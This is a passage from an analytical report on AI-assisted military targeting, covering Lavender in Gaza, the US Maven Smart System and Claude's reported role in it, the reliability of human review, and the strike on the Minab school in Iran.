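Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the scores come from positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, analysts give the program data on people they already believe to be militants, along with data on the general population, which nobody has sorted into militants and civilians. The program then looks for other people who resemble the suspected militants. Human Rights Watch bases this view on a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". It believes the tool was Lavender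 or something built on the same technology.

The signs that raise someone's score are not public. A book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, describes a similar machine and gives examples, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Moving often might be unusual in peacetime, but by late November 2023 the war had displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza, so this sign would have fitted most of the population.

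Next, officers choose the score at which someone becomes a potential target. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., said that when they ran out of people above the usual threshold, they attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors were shouting at them for more targets. B. also said that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the program flagged police officers and civil defence workers too.

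A person then checked the name. In earlier wars this was a long process, used only when the target was a senior commander. Several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to the Guardian's version of the same testimony, relayed in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After 7 October the army decided that it could kill any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on officers could adopt its lists without looking at the raw intelligence. For junior targets they checked only that the person was a man, because the military wings of both groups have no women.

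Approved names went into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when the person's phone showed he had come home. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit, chose a bomb and passed the house on for attack. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive guided bombs.

### The claims and the reply

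In a statement on its use of data technologies, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect information from existing sources. It denies that the database is a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. For both operatives and objects, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after considering military, legal and humanitarian questions.

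| Claim | Whose account | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's six sources; B. called it the peak | No such kill list exists |
| About one in ten was wrong | Abraham's sources, describing an internal check | The army verifies the database's data |
| A check took about 20 seconds | B., describing B.'s own work | An analyst examines each target independently |
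| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two sources, who gave different limits | Staff assess each strike individually |

Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, while the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require. Officers under pressure can skip a sound procedure. The IDF also denies that its tools select targets "autonomously", but the sources said that a person approved each target and that the approval meant very little. The IDF gives no figures for how many suggestions its analysts reject or how long they spend on each.

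IDF officers used to make stronger claims for the tools. In November 2023 an IDF spokesperson said that the Gospel allowed the army to "produce targets at a fast pace". The head of data science said in the 2023 talk that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. If he was describing Lavender, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool only organises information. He also insisted in the talk that people of "flesh and blood" take the decisions.

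The officers' testimony has weaknesses too. Six people can't have seen the whole of a large operation, and they disagree about when the army bombed junior fighters on a large scale. One, E., said that this happened only in the first week or two. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another source said that the army added everyone on them to the tracking system some weeks later. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior fighters happened before the 20-second check became routine. But several of these officers defended the method (B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago"), so they had no obvious reason to make it look careless.

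### What later reporting has added

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but did not confirm any other technical details about it. The organization could not establish when or where the army used any of the tools, or what other intelligence army staff consulted alongside them.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published a longer investigation. In the version that the NZ Herald reprinted, an intelligence official says that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the IDF says that its tools have reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. The Jerusalem Post reported another of the investigation's findings, that senior officers had argued among themselves about whether the recommendations were getting enough scrutiny. Their disagreement is some evidence from inside the army for +972's account,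 though it doesn't confirm the 20 seconds that +972 reported.

The Post also reported that soldiers used facial recognition to match images of people in their homes against Lavender's data, according to TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* (2024), a summary by Turkey's state broadcaster. This could have corrected some mistakes about identity, such as when someone had lent their phone to another person. Before bombing 50 buildings in northern Gaza, staff also used software that compared the number of active phones in the area with its estimated population. It gave the go-ahead if less than 25% of the residents seemed to be there. Soldiers told the Post that this missed children without phones and people whose phones were switched off.

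The largest addition is *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the Guardian that premiered in Venice in September 2026 and takes its title from the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The Lavender report had six such sources. But Abraham directed the film with Rachel Szor, and it also uses earlier reporting, so it isn't an independent check on his articles. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. In a statement updated a month after the premiere, the IDF still calls the main media claims "completely false".

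The figures of 37,000 people, one in ten and 20 seconds therefore still rest mainly on what officers told Abraham for the 2024 article. His sources also said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to attack in their homes, partly because of American pressure. By then most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed, so tracking people to a family address no longer worked well.

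### The arithmetic of approval

If the sources' figures are roughly right, a simple formula gives the number of mistakes that reviewers would let through. Let N be the number of proposals, e the share of them that are false, and d the catch rate, the share of false proposals that reviewers reject. Then:

false proposals approved = N × e × (1 − d)

If the software makes N = 37,000 proposals and a fraction e = 0.1 of them are false, there are 3,700 false proposals. Reviewers with a catch rate of 0.2 would approve 2,960 of these, and reviewers with a catch rate of 0.8 would approve 740. Both catch rates are assumptions, because nobody has published the real one.

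Approval also didn't guarantee a strike. The tracking software had to find the person, the expected civilian deaths had to be within the limit, and the army had to have a bomb and an aircraft available. One source, C., spoke of having "another 36,000 waiting" after each target. So 2,960 is an estimate of wrong approvals, and the number of attacks on wrongly identified people could be much lower. It isn't an estimate of deaths either, since a bomb that destroys a house usually kills other people too.

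The sources' description of the check gives some idea of the catch rate. If reviewers rejected only women, they would have caught none of the men whom the program had marked by mistake. The catch rate would then equal the share of women among the false proposals, so a rate of 0.2 would mean that one in five was a woman.

The 10% is also uncertain. If the sample was 300 people, the true share of errors could be between about 7% and 13% from sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. The threshold matters more, because staff checked the sample at one point in the war, and B. said that the number of people marked rose and fell as officers moved the threshold. If 37,000 was the total at a lower threshold than the one staff had tested, the share of false proposals was probably higher. If 20% of the proposals were false and the catch rate was 0.2, reviewers would approve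 5,920 false proposals.

The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is much broader than membership of its military wing because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The law generally treats such a worker as a civilian, so the actual share of false proposals could be well above 10% even if the check was honest and careful.

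At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,170 hours, which a hundred reviewers could complete in eight working days. The targeting directorate alone had several hundred staff. B. reported doing dozens of checks a day, and even 60 would take only 20 minutes. B. no doubt had other work to do on each target, such as estimating civilian deaths, but each check could have been several times longer without taking up most of the day.

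### What a 20-second check can establish

According to B., it doesn't take long to hear whether a voice is male or female, so the check seems to have involved listening to a recording. A reviewer can reliably tell the difference in 20 seconds. A reviewer might also notice that a name doesn't match the file, or that the speaker is obviously a child, if asked to look for that. One source said that Lavender marked some minors, and that being over 17 "was not a condition".

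The reviewer can't find out in that time whether the man belongs to Hamas's military wing. That would require reading the intelligence behind the score and looking for an innocent explanation, as the analyst did with the bakery. The man may have been in the same chat group as a militant because they are cousins. Abraham's sources listed the people Lavender tended to mark by mistake: relatives of militants, police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that once belonged to one. Checking that the target is male would rule out few of the men in these groups.

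B. said the most common mistake involved phones. Suppose a Hamas fighter gives his old phone to his younger brother. The brother gets a high score because of the number's history. The reviewer hears a man's voice and approves him as a target. That evening the phone connects to a tower near the family home, the tracking software sends an alert, and the army bombs the house with the brother inside.

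Abraham's sources answered that the program was right nine times out of ten, and one officer argued that in a war nobody has time to build a case against every junior fighter. An army sometimes has to act on a probability, and 90% would satisfy Norway's standard of "more likely than not". But the 90% is the accuracy of the list as a whole. A reviewer can't use it to tell the fighter from his brother, and the duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each person on the list. Checking who now used the phone would often have been feasible, particularly when the person was asleep at home and not about to attack anyone.

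This also limits what the experiments on deference can explain here. In those studies, people often accepted bad advice despite having evidence against it. The officers, however, described a rule against looking for such evidence, so even a less trusting reviewer who followed it would have approved the same men.

### Whether the later stages verify the target

The main legal defence of both tools is that analysts use them only for early intelligence work and that people verify each target later. If the IDF works this way, Lavender's error rate matters much less, because analysts use its scores only to decide where to start. The IDF also has a reasonable case for needing such tools, because it was fighting an organisation with tens of thousands of members who hid among civilians, and nobody could review all the data on them manually.

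Critics reply that the later stages may depend on the same data as the first. In the example of the two brothers, the score, the recorded voice and the location all come from one phone, so all three checks would agree and be wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly argues that bias in the model can narrow the intelligence available to analysts later. It also found no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

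Human Rights Watch considers phone data too inaccurate to confirm a particular person's location, and notes that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, which made it hard to keep phones charged. Abraham reports that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. A later check adds protection if it uses new information, such as live drone footage of the door. The IDF's procedures require analysts to consult additional information only "to the extent additional sources are relevant", which leaves much to the analyst's judgement.

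The review was probably also stricter for higher-ranking targets. One of Abraham's sources said that verifying a target was worth an officer's time for a senior commander but not for a junior fighter. The army's description of its process could therefore be accurate for a few hundred commanders and badly wrong for thousands of others.

Lawyers who have studied the systems differ over how much they can conclude from this evidence. Human Rights Watch holds that the tools risk leading Israeli forces to break the law. Its main objection to Lavender is that the program creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further in the interview *‘Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system’* (2026), arguing that the way Israel uses Lavender leads to systematic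 violations. That conclusion is sound if the sources described the practice correctly, because checking the target's sex does almost nothing to verify that he is a fighter. If analysts investigated each name, as the IDF says they did, most of the argument about verification fails. Andersin focuses less on what happened in Gaza than on what commanders should do, which is to understand how such systems produce their results and take enough time to verify them.

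The limits on civilian deaths raise a separate legal problem. Two of Abraham's sources said the army set one limit for all junior targets, and +972's earlier sources described general directives such as "Collateral Damage 5", which let staff act on any file with five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The IDF says its procedures forbid strikes "on a category basis". If the sources are right, officers were breaking those procedures as well as skipping the judgement that proportionality requires.

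In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972 that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) objects to judging the strikes one by one. About 48 hours into the war, according to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that the need for approval had slowed the bombing, and that software removed this limit by supplying thousands of targets, each with its own legal justification, that officers could approve in seconds.

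The formula supports part of this argument. If a better program halved the share of false proposals but the army approved four times as many targets, the army would approve twice as many false ones, assuming that reviewers caught the same share as before. Even with no false proposals, more strikes on family homes would kill more civilians. But software can't account for all the increase. The government wanted heavier bombing, and commanders decided that junior fighters were worth attacking at home and set how many civilians could die with them.

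## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, has more functions than the Gospel or Lavender reportedly have. It combines data from many sources on one map, marks objects that might be targets, recommends weapons and sends strike requests up the chain of command. US forces used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

The Pentagon has demonstrated parts of Maven in public, so outsiders know more about what its users see than about what users of the Israeli programs see. But much of what is publicly known about Maven's history comes from one 2026 book, *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. A review in Lawfare praises the book's neutrality but says readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes got a curated view.

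### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones recorded more video than anyone could watch. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that analysts typically spent 16-hour days looking for small signs of a threat (*Written Statement for the Record*). Software would scan the video and alert an analyst to anything of interest, but the analyst would still have to work out what it was.

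Early versions of Maven were bad at identifying people and objects. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson says that the algorithms could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, as practised analysts could. Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point cut its categories to two, people and vehicles, although the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart. The algorithms later improved, notably while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. In one case Manson describes, Ukrainian forces hit an apparent mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

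Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. By then the military was finding that detection was only part of the problem. During exercises with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers still worked from whiteboards and slides, so the steps after detection remained slow. The Maven team therefore built a platform for the whole process.

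The platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command alone in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. It has more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley's testimony. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. All the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations) now use it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that its use has spread to logistics and budgeting.

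### From detection to strike on the screen

Stanley demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026, two weeks into the war. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has a transcript and captions of the screens, which give roughly this sequence:

| Stage | What the person sees | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Drone video in which the software has drawn boxes around vehicles | Picks a vehicle |
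| Nomination | A menu with the option "Nominate to board" | Clicks on it |
| Target board | Cards in columns that run from "deliberate" and "dynamic" to "complete" | Takes the decision that each column calls for |
| Choice of weapon | Available units, with the software's best match on top | Sets priorities such as speed or fuel, then accepts a match |
| Strike | The proposed course of action | Approves it and orders the strike |
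| Damage assessment | A panel listing the target as more than 95% destroyed | Reviews the result |

Stanley described nominating a target as "left click, right click, left click". The target in the example was a car in a car park, and the software's top match was a heavy machine gun on an armoured vehicle that could engage the car in 4 minutes 23 seconds. Stanley said the whole process used to take hours and require eight or nine separate systems.

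In this sequence the software marks vehicles, and a person decides which one to nominate. This is closer to selecting a target than to approving a building that a program has already labelled an ammunition store. The software does propose the weapon. CSET's researchers had doubted that software could match weapons to targets reliably, but the Pentagon now presents this as one of Maven's main functions.

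The demonstration does not show how anyone knew that the car was a lawful target. In the bakery case, Maven could draw a box around every lorry, but clicking on one would not show whether it carried ammunition or flour. None of the columns in Flecto's captions is named after vetting, validation or legal review. Stanley said each column involves a different kind of decision, so staff may do that work within a column, or they may do it away from the screen. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how fast Maven can move a target through the process than of how carefully people consider the target.

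Armies could also automate more of the sequence. In May 2026 Palantir representatives described to Janes, a defence publisher, a set-up in which a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor directly to the weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* gives the example of sending a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot would only have to release the missile. The pilot could still refuse, but someone else would already have approved the target. Palantir's UK defence lead said a human remains in the loop and that each military decides how much to automate, within the law.

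### Claude and other language models

Maven also uses large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude filled this role up to spring 2026, when the Pentagon was already making its suppliers remove it. Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action. An anonymous official at the agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from object-recognition software.

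Accounts conflict over how far the models propose targets themselves. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can process damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. A news report from the first weeks of the war, excerpted on the link blog skybrian, also says the system has proposed targets, tracked logistics and summarised intelligence.

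Other reports describe a smaller role for the language models or leave their role uncertain. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) argues that language models played no part in the targeting for that strike. In March, Business Insider could not independently confirm that US forces were using Maven in Iran or that Claude was part of it, according to a repost in Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026). Officials have since confirmed the use of Maven. Breaking Defense reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, each day during the air war. That is heavy use, but the figure doesn't show what the models were used for.

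Some of the disagreement may come from the word "generate". If analysts compiled a list of 500 sites before the war and a language model sorted it by importance, one observer might say that the model had generated a target list and another that people had selected every target. The officer reading the list might not be able to tell whether the model had chosen the sites or only sorted them.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

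The best-known figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps developed the platform, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and visited one exercise in June 2023. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

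That comparison measures output, and Probasco's account has no figures on how often either cell chose wrongly. The exercises ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, where there were no civilians for a reviewer to miss. The account does describe soldiers noticing that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and working with the developers to improve it.

Much of the saving in staff could have come from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that held for all 2,000 staff, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. The new cell has only 20 members, so some of the human analysis may have been cut too. This estimate is uncertain because Cukor's percentages were a rough remark rather than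 a measurement, and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts.

Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go further and make one thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people did that, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, made a bolder claim about the Iran war in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this is at least a 1,200-fold gain in output per person, far more than the other published figures. Working twelve hours a day without a day off, that person would have had about five minutes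 per target.

### What the 13,000 targets in Iran were

Klare reports that, according to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The Israeli army reported a higher average in Gaza, about 430 a day over the first 35 days.

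Officials describe Maven's part in this loosely. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform "enabled" the strikes and cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same statement, the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. These may be different parts of the job, but neither figure reveals how long a person looked at each target. Nor is 13,000 a count of targets that software found. It could include all of these:

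- a missile factory that analysts put on a list years ago, and that Maven only displayed and matched to a weapon;
- a launcher that Maven's software marked in new drone video, and that a user then nominated;
- a building that a language model put forward because intelligence reports seemed to point to it.

Software processed the factory as a target but clearly proposed the building. The launcher falls between them because the software drew attention to it and a person decided to treat it as a target.

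No published figures divide the 13,000 in this way, but a large share were probably like the factory. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who describe thousands of staff building huge target lists ahead of possible conflicts. The White House total includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, most of which would have been in the same place for years. The first day's thousand probably also came largely from such lists, since planners had time to prepare them. Manson says the first day's strikes were not "exclusively down to AI".

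A reviewer needs to check different things in each case. With the factory, the main danger is an out-of-date file, which appears to have been the problem in the strike on the Minab school. With the launcher, the reviewer can check the video to see whether the object is a launcher. The proposed building is the hardest to check because the reviewer has to assess the model's inference, much as with the house that scored 87.

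### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. It was the first attack in which Maven is known to have played a part and civilians were reportedly killed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, combines an account from Manson's book with an interview a survivor gave to the US broadcaster NPR.

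The survivor, a 35-year-old named Barakat, said two friends were driving him home after a day's work at an olive press. They were about 300 metres from the compound. Most US surveillance was focused on the raid, and the people watching had missed the vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

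If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person mistakenly treated it as hostile. The commander selected the target in the ordinary sense, since nothing in the account suggests that Maven labelled the men as fighters or recommended attacking them.

Even so, the detection probably changed what happened, since the vehicle might otherwise have driven on unnoticed. In the middle of a raid, a commander had to decide whether it was bringing enemy reinforcements, which the detection alone couldn't show. Barisha is weak evidence of automation bias, because what else the commander knew and how long there was to decide aren't public. It is better evidence that a more sensitive detector can endanger civilians by finding more people about whom someone must decide quickly. The same detector could have saved the soldiers' lives if the men in the vehicle had been fighters.

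### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars also compared reported US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived there according to Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
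|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier share, one in seven, was only about nine of 64 strikes, so chance could fairly easily produce a difference of this size.

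This pattern would fit with Maven helping US forces find more targets, but other things also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions, according to The Intercept (2019). Under the earlier rules, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, or more dangerous ones, without new software.

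The increase in strikes also seems to have started before Maven arrived. The United States launched 48 strikes in Somalia in President Obama's eight years, according to figures in Common Dreams. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 35 air and drone strikes in 2017 alone. The Bureau lists 45 for 2018, Maven's first full year there. Between 2 and 11 civilians were reported killed that year, compared with between 0 and 15 in 2017, so the ranges show no clear rise.

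The counts of civilian casualties are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars' numbers are probably much closer to the truth, but they depend on what people in a war zone manage to report.

To show that Maven caused some of the deaths, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely releases that information. It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia relied on the early software. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

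Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. That helps explain why the Pentagon tried out new software there, and it may also explain some of the deaths, whether or not the software contributed to them.

Airwars' main finding, in Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is narrower than a claim that AI killed more civilians. The Somali figures support the finding, though they can't rule out that even more people would have been killed under looser rules without Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians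 in war.

### Whether human approval is enough

The military's first argument for Maven is that, without software, most of the available video and imagery would go unwatched, including images that might show civilians near a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed can also save lives if it lets US forces destroy a launcher before it fires.

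The case for Maven also rests on people staying in charge. Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that a human always "makes the ultimate decision". Bivens, in *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, is suspicious of this remark because the executive added that this was "the current setup". CSIS goes further, saying that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. It bases this on how easily users can validate the software's labels, and cites no error rates. In the experiments on automation bias, people often accepted wrong advice even when it would have been easy to check.

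On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch had warned in its briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that armies were bringing AI into choices about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh civilian harm.

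The pace of the Iran campaign doesn't prove the witnesses' doubts right, though they are reasonable. Reviewing 340 targets a day for half an hour each would take 170 hours of work, or about 22 people working eight-hour shifts, which a military of that size could easily provide. If reviewers had much less time, commanders had either assigned too few people or wanted quicker answers. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

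A bill that three House members introduced in July 2026 would instead require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Barisha, such a rule might have made the commander look for another sign that the men in the vehicle were fighters, if a vehicle that Maven had only detected counted as an AI-generated target. The rule might not apply to a building that analysts had listed years earlier and that Maven only matched to a missile.

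## The strike on the school in Minab

The school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, seems to have been one of the buildings that analysts had listed years before the war. It stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force separate from the regular army. US records still described the building as military when a US strike destroyed it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

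By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike. Outsiders know about the mistake mostly from anonymous officials, and often from one news outlet retelling another's report.

### From naval building to primary school

The building was once part of the base. It became a school more than a decade before the strike, and a fence went up between it and the base, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Satellite images showed the new walls and separate entrances, and later a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry.

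At least one American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described a naval facility. A US official told the AP that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school.

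The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. An error caused by an outdated entry was therefore foreseeable, even if nobody could have guessed which entry was wrong.

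The New York Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the analyst spotted the changes and the school had already been open for several years. If both reports are right, even the old image may have shown the walls. A reviewer who had already read "naval facility" could easily have taken them for walls inside a base, which is the kind of anchoring psychologists would expect.

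### The morning of the strike

Saturday, 28 February, was a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and the staff in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many families had not yet arrived when the first missile hit.

A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). The provincial governor gave an earlier time, around 10:45, in a March report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved some pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school. The attack also hit the base next door, where Amnesty International (2026) counted 12 damaged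 structures.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that a US Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, was aimed at the school and that at least 156 people died there, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Other reports give the mission's figure as 157, probably because there are two careful counts. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites both when describing the mission's findings. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead in April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under.

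Earlier figures varied more. Iranian state media reported 40 deaths within hours, around 150 by the next day and 168 soon afterwards, while several American outlets reported at least 175 in March. Official breakdowns were also unreliable at first. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120 (Amnesty International, *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). Rescuers had been trying to count the dead from body parts during an internet blackout, so the errors need not have been deliberate. The government did use the deaths for propaganda, and it kept the figure of 168 in its slogans.

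The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike on the base. More than a month later, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted the mistake and described the operation in less than a month.

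The missiles in Minab hit the building that the planners meant to hit, as far as anyone has reported, but the planners were wrong about what it was. More accurate missiles or a better check of the coordinates would not have saved anyone in the school. The error was different when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, because its planners had the wrong location for the building they meant to hit.

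### What officials have said about the software

In the first days after the strike, many people blamed AI, particularly Anthropic's Claude, which was in the news because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) corrected part of this by noting that Claude was one component of the much larger Maven system. On 11 March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role. The same day, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the strike to a US military "targeting error", which could mean a mistake by a person or by a program.

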